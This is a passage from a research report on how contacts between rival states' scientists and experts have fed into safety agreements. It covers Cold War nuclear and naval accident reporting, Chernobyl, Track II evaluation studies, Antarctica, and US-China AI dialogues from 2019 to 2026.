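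If Ding is right, rivals can share simple safety ideas before relations improve, and can do so through a public speech. Contact between scientists matters most for complex technology, which governments have so far shared only after relations improved. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) concludes from the PAL case that a record of contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation. That conclusion fits the Russian programmes of the 1990s better than McNaughton's speech. RAND also warns that safety help can advance a rival's abilities, and suggests that with China it may be safer to discuss incident reporting than to cooperate on the technology.

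### Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion and could lead to war (U.S. Department of State, *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*). The owner of the weapon would try to disarm or destroy it. Each side would also report unidentified objects that its missile warning system detected, if these could lead to war, and give notice of missile launches beyond its territory in the other's direction. Urgent messages would go over the hotline.

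The agreement requires very little of the reporting government, which does not have to explain an incident's cause, admit inspectors or tell the public. Each government also judges for itself whether an incident is dangerous enough to report, so an embarrassed government could decide that an accident posed no risk of war and say nothing.

Officials worked out the text in a special group under the two delegations to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, so it followed the thaw that began when those talks opened in 1969. It also outlasted that thaw. In the spring of 1985, before Reagan and Gorbachev had met, the two governments made a small addition covering incidents involving third parties such as terrorists. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms ‘Understandings’* reports that they did so in a standing commission they had set up in 1972. That commission, created during the thaw,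 had kept working through the freeze that followed.

### Navies that reported on themselves

In the late 1960s American and Soviet warships sometimes bumped into each other, and aircraft from both sides made threatening passes. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States proposed talks in March 1968 and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. John Warner, the US Navy secretary, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement at the Moscow summit in May 1972. The agreement required crews to keep their distance, use agreed signals and stop simulating attacks on each other. The navies would send complaints through naval attachés, the officers who represent them at embassies, and delegations would meet every year to review incidents.

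Privacy made it easier to admit faults. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the American naval staff had a rubber stamp that marked papers for American and Soviet eyes only. Peter Schoette, a diplomat who attended two reviews in the mid-1980s, recalled a Soviet admiral who admitted that one of his pilots had broken the rules and said the pilot would be punished. Schoette called this unheard of in arms control.

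The yearly reviews narrowly survived the invasion of Afghanistan. In April 1980 the United States accused Soviet forces of repeated violations around the Harlan County, an American ship watching an exercise in the Barents Sea. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, writes that the head of the US Navy considered postponing the review due in Moscow that May. A Pentagon lawyer objected that postponement would let the Soviets claim the Americans had broken the accord, and that the review was the proper place to complain. The delegation went but declined the lavish trips its hosts usually arranged. Soviet officers protested that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

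John Lehman, Warner's successor under Reagan, said in 1983 that when the Americans complained of a pattern of Soviet harassment at these meetings, "those practices stopped". His own navy had changed how its aircraft approached Soviet bombers. In 1985 he said that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. Lehman was a hawkish official with little reason to flatter Moscow, so he is a fairly good witness. But the agreement did not end the danger. Bogart (2018), in *Book Review*, notes that Winkler's history lists more than 300 reportable incidents since 1972 involving the American navy and the Soviet, Russian or Chinese navy.

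The naval reviews involved no channel between scientists, but they resembled one in that the participants shared a profession, disliked the same risks and could talk without the press. Unlike most scientists, they could also change their own side's behavior, because an admiral who admitted a fault could order his crews to stop. Still, the Soviet navy waited until the strategic arms talks were under way before agreeing to negotiate, and good relations between the navies did not visibly help prevent the freeze of the early 1980s.

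### Silence after Chernobyl, then a report

When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government did not warn its neighbours. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later, and Moscow issued a brief statement only that evening. Gorbachev did not speak about the accident on television until 14 May. No treaty required the Soviet Union to notify Sweden, since the 1971 agreement dealt with accidents that might start a war with the United States.

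Four months later, Soviet scientists gave an unusually full account of the accident. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, had agreed with Moscow to hold a review meeting in Vienna from 25 to 29 August. Valery Legasov, a chemist from the Kurchatov Institute, led 28 Soviet specialists and spoke to about 500 experts from more than 50 countries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Won’t Scrap Atomic Energy Plans*. The British mission, UKMIS Vienna, called the presentations "serious and well-prepared" in a telegram from the meeting. The Christian Science Monitor's *Despite revealing Chernobyl hearings, nagging questions remain* reported that Legasov was pleased with the mood of "solidarity, rather than criticism".

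The scientists were speaking for their government. The document they presented, the USSR State Committee on the Utilization of Atomic Energy's *The Accident at the Chernobyl' Nuclear Power Plant and Its Consequences* (1986), took its material from the conclusions of an official commission. Its account of the sequence of events was frank, but its account of the cause was much less so. Physics Today's *Soviets Assess Cause of Chernobyl Accident* (1986) noted that the report heavily blamed the reactor staff for breaking operating rules.

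The reactor's design was also at fault. Losing cooling water slows the nuclear reaction in most Western reactors, but it sped up the reaction in the Chernobyl type, where the water absorbed neutrons that would otherwise have kept the reaction going. The control rods, which operators lower into a reactor to shut it down, could briefly increase the power as they entered. Minutes of a Politburo meeting in July 1986, published after the Soviet collapse, show that officials had discussed the design faults weeks before the scientists went to Vienna.

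Blaming the operators also suited the scientists' audience. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, Western nuclear professionals repeated the Soviet emphasis on human error to reassure people at home that such an accident could not happen there. The IAEA's safety advisers largely accepted this explanation in their first report and did not put much more of the blame on the reactor's design until 1992. So both sides at the meeting had reasons to prefer blaming the operators. The practical harm was probably limited, because Soviet engineers were already modifying the other reactors of this type.

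Legasov took his own life in April 1988, the day after the second anniversary of the accident. Nuclear Engineering International's *Legasov suicide leaves unanswered questions* reported that Pravda published extracts from his memoirs the following month. The record does not show how much his work on the accident contributed to his death.

### The convention and the operators' association

On 26 September 1986, governments adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. It requires a state to tell the IAEA and the countries that may be affected what happened, when and where, if an accident at a nuclear facility may send dangerous radioactive material across a border. The state may provide some details in confidence. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary.

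The convention came a month after Legasov's report but did not result from it. At the opening of the Vienna meeting, Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, announced that the agency had already drawn up schemes for accident notification, according to the British delegate John Gittus in *IAEA Post Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986). In May, Gorbachev had called for an international warning system in a television speech, and Western leaders had called for a convention.

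Experts nevertheless supplied much of the content. In January 1985, more than a year before the explosion, the IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents whose fallout might cross borders. Governments turned the idea into a binding treaty within five months of the disaster. This is close to the process Haas described, in which leaders turn to experts' existing ideas after a shock.

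Verdragenbank's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, a Dutch government treaty record, shows that Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan joined the convention in 2025. Uzbekistan accepted the duty to report accidents but refused to be bound by the clause that would let an outside judge settle disputes.

Plant operators also wanted to learn from smaller mishaps that no treaty covered. In May 1989 operators from both sides of the Cold War met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators. Members report mishaps to one another and send teams of engineers to inspect each other's plants. The association keeps the inspection reports confidential so that managers can admit weaknesses without making them public. As a result, the public cannot verify much of the system's success.

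| System | Who reports to whom | What they report | What protects the reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 accident agreement | Each government to the other | Incidents that might start a nuclear war | A private line and no duty to explain the cause |
| 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement | Each navy to the other | Dangerous behaviour by ships and aircraft | Confidential records and meetings |
| 1986 notification convention | The state with the accident to the IAEA and affected states | Releases that may cross a border | The right to give details in confidence |
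| World Association of Nuclear Operators | Plant operators to other operators | Mishaps and weaknesses at plants | Confidential inspections by colleagues |

A government has a stronger reason to break a promise to report accidents when other states cannot detect them. After Chernobyl, monitors in Sweden detected the radiation before Moscow admitted the accident, so the Soviet government could hide it for only two days.

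### Calls that nobody answered

The United States proposed a direct line to Moscow in December 1962, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly messages travelled, according to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. The two governments agreed on it the following June. Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* dates its first use to the 1967 Arab-Israeli war. Barack Obama used it in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin against interfering in the American election.

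American attempts to reach China in a crisis have gone worse. In 1998 Washington and Beijing set up a direct telephone link between their presidents. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. Bill Clinton tried to telephone Jiang Zemin to apologise, but Jiang did not take his calls for about a week.

On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near the island of Hainan. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, had come to know senior Chinese officers as an admiral commanding American forces in the Pacific, but he still spent hours trying to get anyone in authority to speak to him. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

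A lack of equipment was not the problem in any of these cases. Chinese leaders may have refused the call because they wanted to agree on a position before anyone spoke, or because they wanted to show their anger. A leader who accepts an apology immediately also gives up some bargaining power.

The U.S. Naval Institute article, whose author advised an American delegation in talks with China, gives another reason why military contacts are weak. The 1972 naval accord with Moscow bound the two governments, but the 1998 maritime safety agreement with China, like the agreements that followed it, bound only the two defence ministries. China's central government has repeatedly ordered its ministry to break off contacts, usually over Taiwan. The two countries also disagree about which waters are international and now publicise each other's dangerous manoeuvres, so a Chinese admiral has little reason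 to admit a pilot's mistake.

Another advantage of the naval reviews with Moscow was that they were due on a known date whatever the state of relations. Skipping one required a decision and could look like a breach of the agreement, whereas an official could ignore a phone call without breaking a promise. That is why the American delegation went to Moscow in 1980. Politics could still delay a review, as when the United States postponed the 1985 meeting by six months after a Soviet soldier killed an American officer in East Germany. The reviews were still going in May 2021, when the two navies met in Moscow, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021).

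### A vaccine that changed medicine and left politics alone

American and Soviet scientists worked together successfully on polio in the 1950s. Albert Sabin, a virologist in Cincinnati, had developed an oral vaccine from weakened live virus. He could not easily test it on a large scale at home, because millions of American children had already received Jonas Salk's injected vaccine. The Soviet Union had a growing polio problem and many unvaccinated children.

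Mikhail Chumakov and other Soviet virologists visited the United States in January 1956, and Albert Sabin went to the Soviet Union that June. With both governments' permission, Sabin supplied the virus strains from which Soviet laboratories made his oral polio vaccine. By 1960 Soviet doctors had given it to more than 70 million people. The World Health Organization sent Dorothy Horstmann, a Yale physician, to examine the trials, and she judged them favourably. The United States began licensing the vaccine in 1961.

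The Soviet results almost certainly brought the American licence forward, so the scientists influenced a government decision about medicine, but there is no comparable sign that they influenced one about security. Their visits began after the 1955 Geneva summit and continued even after the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian uprising. By the time the vaccine was in wide use in America, the two governments had been through the U-2 affair, the building of the Berlin Wall and the Cuban missile crisis.

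Vaccine work is general scientific exchange, not safety cooperation in the sense used here, but it is a useful test of Mitrany's hope that practical work would gradually bring peace. The scientists met a real need, trusted each other and saved many lives, yet relations still got worse. Kydd's theory offers an explanation. Sharing a vaccine revealed nothing about either side's intentions, because a government planning to attack its rival would want to protect its own children from polio as much as a peaceful one would.

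### What prompted the sharing

| Case | Relations at the time | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Polio vaccine, 1956 | Warmer, after the Geneva summit | Scientists' persuasion |
| Speech about PALs, 1962 | Tense, after the Cuban missile crisis | An American government decision |
| Hotline, 1963 | First act of a thaw | A near-disaster |
| Accident agreement, 1971 | Warmer, during arms talks | Negotiators' shared fear of accidental war |
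| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Warmer by the time Moscow accepted talks | Collisions and near-misses |
| Chernobyl report and convention, 1986 | Warmer, after the first Reagan-Gorbachev summit | A disaster and a leader's decision to disclose |
| Operators' association, 1989 | Warmer | The same disaster |

Only the speech about PALs clearly came before a thaw, and it did not depend on scientists meeting across the border. Only the polio work began with persuasion by scientists. In the other cases, leaders acted because something had gone wrong or nearly had, usually when relations were already improving. The timing of the Chernobyl disclosure suggests that both the accident and the improving relations mattered. A disaster alone had not been enough in 1957, when a tank of nuclear waste exploded at a Soviet plutonium plant in the Urals and the government did not publicly acknowledge it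 until 1989.

Nuclear cooperation between the United States and China also followed a political opening, in the early 1970s, according to Hecker (2026) in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*. The two governments opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016. NTI (2026), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, says strategic competition has since derailed their official work on nuclear security. Experts from the two countries still met at the centre in July 2026, in a private dialogue that has continued since 2018.

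## Comparisons across cases and statistical studies

To estimate how often scientists' proposals reach governments, researchers have to compare many channels, including ones that achieved nothing. Most such comparisons cover Track II talks in general, where academics, retired officers and former officials outnumber scientists.

### How evaluators judge a dialogue

Evaluators usually start with the participants, who are the easiest people to ask. Krasovska and Kyselova (2026), in *Guide for Evaluation of Facilitated Dialogues*, a handbook for Ukrainian practitioners, distinguish changes in the participants from changes in the groups they belong to and changes in national laws and institutions. They think the final meeting is the best time to assess early results, because most participants are still in the room. They warn that tracking later effects becomes difficult after three or four years.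 The American-Soviet talks on missile defences began in 1964 and the treaty followed in 1972, so an evaluation that ended after four years would have missed it.

It is also hard to tell what a dialogue caused, since wars, elections and official talks affect the same relationship at the same time. Confidentiality usually rules out recordings. The HD Centre, a Geneva organisation that mediates in armed conflicts, warns in *Valuing peace* (2017) that outside evaluators may interfere with mediation. It prefers light reporting that protects discretion and gives donors some assurance about their money. This approach is sensible where a leak could endanger people, but it means the organisation that needs the funding controls most of the evidence.

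Practitioners may also misjudge their own work. Rouhana (2000), in *Interactive Conflict Resolution*, found that most organisers of problem-solving workshops never specified what the workshop should change in the conflict, or how. Rouhana, who had helped run such workshops, warned that practitioners' motives and habits of thought lead them to overestimate their impact.

In his synthesis of the field, *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, Peter Jones writes that no two processes are the same and some are wildly different, which makes it hard to combine cases. *Best Practices in the Measurement and Evaluation of Track Two Dialogues* concludes that a standard test is therefore hard to devise, and proposes taking a series of snapshots of each dialogue instead. Snapshots can show that participants changed their minds, but not that the meetings were the reason, unless they are compared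 with snapshots of a similar group that did not meet.

### Why there are so few experiments

*Track 2 Dialogues* (Fisher, Tadevosyan and Çuhadar, 2023), an evidence review for the United States Institute of Peace, reports that few researchers have tested dialogues with randomised trials. In such a trial, researchers decide by lot who joins a dialogue, so that the two groups differ only by chance at the start. Most studies find that participants gain empathy and trust, but findings on whether these gains last conflict. Evidence about effects on policy comes mostly from single cases.

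Researchers can run experiments with ordinary citizens. In one that Fisher and colleagues cite, Alexandra Scacco and Shana Warren put young Christian and Muslim men in Nigeria into computer classes together. The contact had little effect on prejudice, but it made the men more generous and less inclined to discriminate.

Nobody can run a randomized experiment with weapons scientists, because governments decide who may travel. There are also too few rival states. Suppose 20 of 40 pairs of rivals were randomly given a channel between their scientists, and 10 of those pairs reconciled, compared with 5 of the pairs without one. The channels would appear to have doubled the rate of reconciliation, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 19 times in 100, so there would still be real doubt about whether the channels had helped.

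### Two regions with many dialogues

Dalia Dassa Kaye's RAND study *Talking to the Enemy* (2007) compared regional security dialogues in the Middle East and South Asia. In the Middle East, about 750 people, some 200 of them from the military, took part in roughly 100 events during the 1990s. Kaye looked for three stages: participants learn new ideas about security, the ideas spread to a wider public, and governments change policy.

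The first stage went well in both regions. Thousands of officers and civilians learned the vocabulary of arms control, although some came away with a worse opinion of their adversary. The second stage mostly failed in the Middle East, where publicly advocating cooperation with Israel was dangerous. South Asia went further, with India and Pakistan adopting several measures that Track II groups had discussed, including advance notice of ballistic missile tests and military exercises. Policy did not change dramatically in either region.

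In South Asia, one unofficial group promoted a gas pipeline from Iran through Pakistan to India. Its dialogue began before the Indian and Pakistani governments revived their peace process, but the pipeline proposal moved to official talks only afterward. Kaye notes that, in general, unofficial channels may be hardest to open when they are most needed.

This comparison cannot isolate the effect of the dialogues. India and Pakistan recognised each other, had many cultural ties and openly debated nuclear weapons after their 1998 tests, while most Arab governments did not recognise Israel. Any of these differences could explain why ideas spread further in South Asia.

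### From the workshop to the negotiating table

In *Assessing transfer from track two diplomacy* (2009), the political scientist Esra Çuhadar removed some of those differences by comparing four initiatives within the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, on water and Jerusalem. "Transfer", a concept similar to the transmission test, is the movement of ideas or people from unofficial talks to official ones. The initiatives helped the negotiating process, for instance by teaching negotiators about the subject, more than they shaped its results.

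Çuhadar found one case in which an initiative did affect a result. Its organisers had passed on their ideas effectively, the negotiators were open to outside information, and political leaders were willing to act. In other cases, one obstacle was that ideas and people reached only one side's negotiating team. The American seismologists who worked in Kazakhstan in 1986 met the same obstacle, persuading the Soviet leadership but not the White House.

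One success in four cases is too little evidence to estimate a success rate. If the cases were a random sample, the result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 80 per cent. The study is more useful for its account of what the successful case had that the others lacked.

A larger inventory, *Oslo and Its Aftermath* (Çuhadar and Dayton 2012), gives better evidence about timing. It identifies 79 Israeli-Palestinian projects between 1992 and 2004 and sorts them by purpose. Some aimed to produce proposals for negotiators, and others to improve relationships.

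| Period | Proposals | Relationships | Both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the Oslo accord of 1993 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Between the accord and the uprising of 2000 | 28 | 14 | 2 | 44 |
| After the uprising began | 9 | 14 | 2 | 25 |

The periods differ in length, so the raw totals exaggerate the decline in projects meant to produce proposals. Organisers began about four of these a year during roughly seven years of official negotiation, and about two a year in the roughly four years after the talks collapsed. Projects on relationships rose from about two a year to more than three. Organisers evidently adjusted their work to the state of official talks, and after the collapse they began fewer of the projects most likely to influence a negotiation.

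The Oslo accord is a partial exception. It grew out of unofficial meetings in Norway between Israeli academics and members of the Palestine Liberation Organization, and Israeli officials later joined the meetings. The accord is about as clear a case of transfer as exists, but the meetings began in early 1993, after Israel had elected a government more willing to compromise and while official talks that had opened in 1991 were stuck. The meetings broke the deadlock after relations had already begun to improve.

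At Camp David in 2000, an Israeli organisation gave its work on Jerusalem to the American mediators, who tried out some of the ideas on the negotiators. The summit still failed, which shows that ideas can reach negotiators, and so pass the transmission test, without changing the outcome.

*Transfer from Track Two Peacebuilding to Track One Peacemaking* (Paffenholz and Hashem, 2022) examines Yemen and Syria, where official ("track one") talks barely moved. It draws on 31 interviews and workshops with 25 people who took part in, organised or funded talks there. It found that unofficial talks had largely failed to influence official ones. Some interviewees named successes but could give little detail. One participant in Syria said, "If there is no track one, it is difficult to see the end product." These were civil wars, but scientists whose governments had stopped negotiating would face the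 same obstacle.

### A statistical study of official and private mediation

*The effectiveness of tracks of diplomacy strategies in third-party interventions* (Böhmelt, 2010) was the first statistical study of diplomatic tracks across a large number of conflicts. Officials tended to be the most effective mediators because they had more resources and leverage, but joint efforts by official and unofficial mediators could do better than either alone.

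Such results are hard to interpret because nobody assigns mediators at random. In this invented example, officials and private mediators are equally good, but officials take on easier conflicts:

| Mediators | Easy conflicts (60 per cent settle) | Hard conflicts (10 per cent settle) | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials | 80 | 20 | 50 of 100 |
| Private mediators | 20 | 80 | 20 of 100 |

Officials appear two and a half times as successful even though they make no difference. The bias could also make officials look less effective than they are, if governments left the easy disputes to private groups.

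Böhmelt dealt with part of this problem by using a Heckman selection model, which estimates two equations together. In simplified form:

z = γw + u

y = βx + e

A conflict gets a mediator if z is above zero, and y, the success of mediation, is known only for those conflicts. The terms w and x represent factors the researcher can measure, such as the length of a war, while u and e represent everything else, such as a leader's private wish for peace. If that wish both attracts mediators and makes agreement easier, u and e rise together, and a simple comparison attributes to the mediator success that resulted from the leader's wish. The model estimates how closely u and e are related and corrects β accordingly.

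This correction accounts for which conflicts receive mediation, but does not by itself account for why officials take one conflict and private groups another, which is the source of bias in the table. The study also covers outsiders who mediate between enemies, whereas most scientist channels bring together the enemies' own experts. Its findings make it plausible that private contact works better alongside official talks, but they do not include a success rate for scientists.

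### Channels that met a freeze

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 provides a rough test of what happens to scientific contact when relations collapse. The Carter administration cut official exchanges. In January 1980 the Soviet government banished Andrei Sakharov to the closed city of Gorky, and the next month the US National Academy of Sciences suspended its joint seminars with the Soviet Academy in protest. The two academies did not sign a new exchange agreement until 1986, after Reagan and Gorbachev met.

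General scientific exchange between the United States and the Soviet Union clearly followed politics. But the American academy set up a committee on arms control in 1980, which began meeting Soviet scientists in 1981. The academy's members were willing to discuss nuclear war with Soviet colleagues while boycotting ordinary seminars with them. A count of total exchanges would not show this difference.

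Pugwash kept meeting too, and held workshops in Geneva on nuclear forces in Europe. The workshops did not stop the new American missiles from arriving in 1983 or Soviet negotiators from leaving the talks. *Dialogue Across Divides* (Christiansen and Simonen, 2025), a history by two Pugwash members, credits the organisation with helping to lay the groundwork for the INF Treaty of 1987. Pugwash may have kept ideas and friendships alive until Gorbachev took office, but there is little evidence that it affected decisions before then.

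An earlier Pugwash effort reached the leaders on both sides but did not lead to talks right away. In June 1967, scientists from France, the United States and the Soviet Union met in Paris and devised a formula for halting the escalation of the Vietnam War. Two of the Frenchmen had contacts in Hanoi, and Henry Kissinger relayed messages to Washington. Christiansen and Simonen quote Robert McNamara as later saying that this laid the foundation for peace talks. But Hanoi rejected the American offer that autumn, and talks opened only in May 1968, after a major communist offensive and an American decision to limit the bombing.

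### Iran, India and Pakistan

Former American officials and Iranian diplomats met privately for years before the 2015 nuclear deal. In 2008 three of the Americans publicly proposed that Iran enrich uranium on its own soil in a plant under multinational ownership. Mohammad Javad Zarif, one of the Iranians in these meetings, became foreign minister in 2013 and negotiated the deal. In a report for Princeton University, Allen, Badr and colleagues treat Iran as a case where Track II supported official goals, and Syria, Bahrain and Lebanon as cases where it had limited influence.

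The meetings certainly gave Zarif practice in talking to Americans, but their effect on the 2015 deal is doubtful. The deal let Iran enrich uranium under strict limits, without multinational ownership. American and Iranian officials had begun secret talks in Oman in 2012, before Iran elected the president who appointed Zarif. Private meetings during the previous decade had brought no agreement. The case therefore fits Risse's view that such contacts affect policy only once a receptive leader is in power. After a second change of leader, Donald Trump withdrew from the deal in 2018, which undid much of the result.

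In South Asia, governments were involved from early on. According to Christiansen and Simonen, the Indian Pugwash group has stayed close to the establishment since the 1970s. The Pakistani physicist Pervez Hoodbhoy recalls that the chairman of his country's Atomic Energy Commission asked him to attend Pugwash because the Indians already did, and called it "pretty harmless". Regular Pugwash meetings on the region began only in the late 1990s, when the two countries' rivalry had become openly nuclear.

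The 2005 agreement between India and Pakistan on missile tests was real safety cooperation, but it covered only planned tests of ballistic missiles. It did not apply when India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan in March 2022, and India did not publicly acknowledge the accident until two days later. In May 2025 the two countries attacked each other with missiles and drones. Two decades of dialogue had produced some useful rules but prevented neither event. Advance notice of tests was never meant to prevent a war, though, so the fighting is stronger evidence against hopes for reconciliation than against the value of the rule.

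### Antarctica, where science came first

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 is stronger evidence that scientists can lead than any of these cases. It grew out of the International Geophysical Year, a programme of coordinated observations of the Earth that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. Twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, worked in Antarctica during the programme. Seven had territorial claims there, and those of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlapped. At a planning conference in Paris in July 1955, delegates agreed to leave politics aside, so that a new station would not strengthen anyone's claim.

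In May 1958 Eisenhower invited eleven other governments to negotiate a treaty on Antarctica. Preparatory talks in Washington lasted more than a year and continued after Khrushchev's ultimatum over Berlin that November. The treaty, signed in December 1959, banned military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions on the continent, froze territorial claims, and let each of the twelve countries inspect any station at any time. The Soviet Union had refused free inspection of its own territory throughout the test ban talks.

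| Test | Evidence from Antarctica |
|---|---|
| Order | American scientists conceived the programme in 1950, but the Soviet Union joined only after Stalin's death in 1953 |
| Transmission | The treaty promises to continue scientific freedom "as applied during the International Geophysical Year" |
| Counterfactual | Governments had failed to settle the claims in the late 1940s, and the stations gave them a working example and a deadline |

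The Antarctic Treaty is one of the few treaties that name the scientific programme they grew out of. Its arrangement on territorial claims also came from the scientists' conference, although Chile had already proposed freezing claims in 1948. The programme changed governments' interests as well as their ideas. Once Soviet scientists had built stations in Antarctica and Moscow intended to keep them, the other countries could no longer reach a settlement without the Soviet Union.

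The observations were general science, but the case is relevant because they led to a safety agreement with inspection. Without them, the agreement would probably have come later or in a weaker form. It did not improve political relations. Five months after the signing, Soviet forces shot down an American spy plane and the Paris summit collapsed. Antarctica also had no permanent population and little military value, so both powers gave up less there than they would have anywhere else, which is roughly what Gray would have predicted.

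### Joint papers and political tension

Counts of jointly written papers provide thousands of observations, which the case studies lack. They can show whether cooperation rises and falls with political relations. They provide little evidence about safety, because most joint papers have nothing to do with it.

After the First World War, Allied scientists excluded their German colleagues from the new international scientific bodies. They lifted the ban in 1926, the year after Germany settled its western borders with France and Belgium at Locarno, so in this case scientists reconciled later than diplomats.

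Scientific ties between the United States and China have also responded to tension, after a delay. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2023* found that joint American-Chinese papers on AI roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021. In 2021, three years after the tariff war began, they grew by only 2.1 per cent, the smallest yearly rise of the period. We would expect a delay, since a paper may take years from first conversation to publication. The pandemic also stopped most travel in 2020, so politics cannot explain the whole slowdown.

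A 2022 analysis in Nature found that the number of researchers listing both an American and a Chinese affiliation had fallen by more than 20 per cent in three years. To get closer to a cause, Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) followed more than 113,000 American scientists before and after the National Institutes of Health began investigating foreign ties in 2018. Those who had worked with Chinese colleagues became less productive than those who had worked with colleagues in other countries. Both groups lived through the same pandemic, which makes government action a more convincing explanation, though closed borders may have harmed ties with China more than ties with other countries.

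There is no good statistical evidence that joint papers improve political relations. The broad trend is discouraging, because American-Chinese collaboration on AI grew fastest in the decade when relations between the two governments deteriorated. Relations might have become even worse without it, but counts of joint papers do not show that.

Papers on AI safety are too recent and too few for this kind of analysis. In October 2023, a year after Washington restricted chip exports to China and weeks before Biden and Xi met in California, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* called for government action against extreme risks. Its authors included American and Chinese researchers, so joint work on the subject was possible while relations were poor. Counting such papers, however, would not show whether any official had acted on one.

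### Where comparisons and histories disagree

In their comparisons, Kaye, Çuhadar, and Paffenholz and Hashem all found that whether ideas reached governments depended heavily on official talks or interested leaders. David Capie, whose work on Southeast Asia Fisher and colleagues summarise, similarly found that ideas are most likely to reach governments in times of change, when leaders are looking for new ones. A history of one success could not have established this, because it contains no cases where the leaders were uninterested.

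The seismic project of 1986 fits this pattern only partly. Gorbachev was receptive, but the scientists had no official negotiations on a complete test ban to inform. The project would therefore score poorly in comparative studies that define success as transfer to official negotiations.

They also disagree about how close participants should be to power. Velikhov's access to Gorbachev was essential in 1986, and most organisers of Israeli-Palestinian talks mainly tried to recruit influential people. Fisher and colleagues cite Herman Kraft's objection that such people have better information and more influence but think less critically about official policy. Çuhadar and Dayton found that most organisers had only a vague idea of how these participants would bring about change. Access seems useful mainly when someone has a specific proposal and a leader to take it to.

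Large successes may also be so rare that comparative studies miss them. If one channel in 50 changed an important decision, a study of four channels would have about a 92% chance of including no such case, and even an inventory of 79 would have about a 20% chance. Finding no large success in a modest sample is therefore weak evidence that they never happen, though it is stronger evidence against a promise that the next channel will produce one.

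## Observation of AI dialogues between the United States and China, 2019 to 2026

American and Chinese experts have met privately since 2019 to discuss the dangers of AI. Their governments held official talks in May 2024 and did not resume them until 2026. These meetings are easy to date, and both governments have published what they agreed. But their internal papers are still secret, so historians cannot yet search them for an expert's memorandum, as they have done with Soviet papers from the Gorbachev era.

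### Brookings and Tsinghua

The longest-running unofficial dialogue, between the Brookings Institution in Washington and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, began in October 2019, in the second year of the tariff war. It brings together former officials, retired officers and academics to discuss AI and national security. John Allen, a retired general who was then president of Brookings, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, led the early rounds. In December 2020 they wrote about the talks in Noema magazine, asking among other things which targets should be off limits to AI weapons. In 2024 the two institutions published a shared glossary of AI terms.

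Ryan Hass and David Edelman, former White House officials who took part in the dialogue, discuss it in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). Edelman says mutual interest keeps the talks going even though the two governments do not trust each other. He argues that officials have no time for a hundred-hour discussion or a fifty-page study, so outsiders can explore ideas for them, and governments can disown the results. Hass says progress is "very jagged", with some meetings seeming to achieve nothing and others achieving a lot.

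Neither man names a government policy that began in the dialogue. Edelman claims only that outsiders may bring better ideas, and concedes that they never have more access than official negotiators. Both men have an interest in the dialogue's reputation, so the modesty of this claim makes it easier to believe.

### Green-Land and Blue-Land

DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, published in May 2024, describes a series of meetings whose American participants include Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. When Shanahan joined, around 2020, the two sides were trying to agree on definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. He recalls that they talked past each other until both put their definitions in writing.

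The Americans used role-play to get beyond general principles. In one exercise, involving the imaginary countries Green-Land and Blue-Land, a faulty algorithm causes one country's weapon to kill a pilot from the other. The players realised that when relations were tense, nobody would believe it was an accident unless the weapon's owner had already done a great deal of work on safety and openness.

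The group then drafted guidelines for testing military AI, including what should happen after an accident. Neither government would let the other's investigators in, so the group tried to set standards for an investigation that the other side could believe, and for keeping the weapon out of use until its owner has fixed the fault.

The discussions could be unpleasant. When the group debated acceptable error rates, a Chinese official suggested that 75 per cent safety was enough and asked whether the cost was "one dead American". The American who told the story thought the official might have been joking. If he really was a serving official, the meeting was closer to Track 1.5 than to Track II.

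The American members met Pentagon officials before the session in Thailand and planned to meet them again afterwards. One member assumes that someone at every meeting is collecting information for Chinese intelligence, but he does not mind because this gets the American view to Beijing faster. A KGB transcript of Sakharov's conversation with American visitors similarly reached Gorbachev in 1987.

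These guidelines come closer to safety cooperation than any other unofficial work on AI, because the two sides jointly wrote rules for preventing and investigating accidents. There is no public sign that either military has adopted them.

### The Beijing red lines

Scientists are more prominent in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, an English country house. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first meeting. The series includes other nationalities besides American and Chinese, since Bengio is Canadian and Russell is British, though he works in California. Participants meet for a few days and then publish a joint statement.

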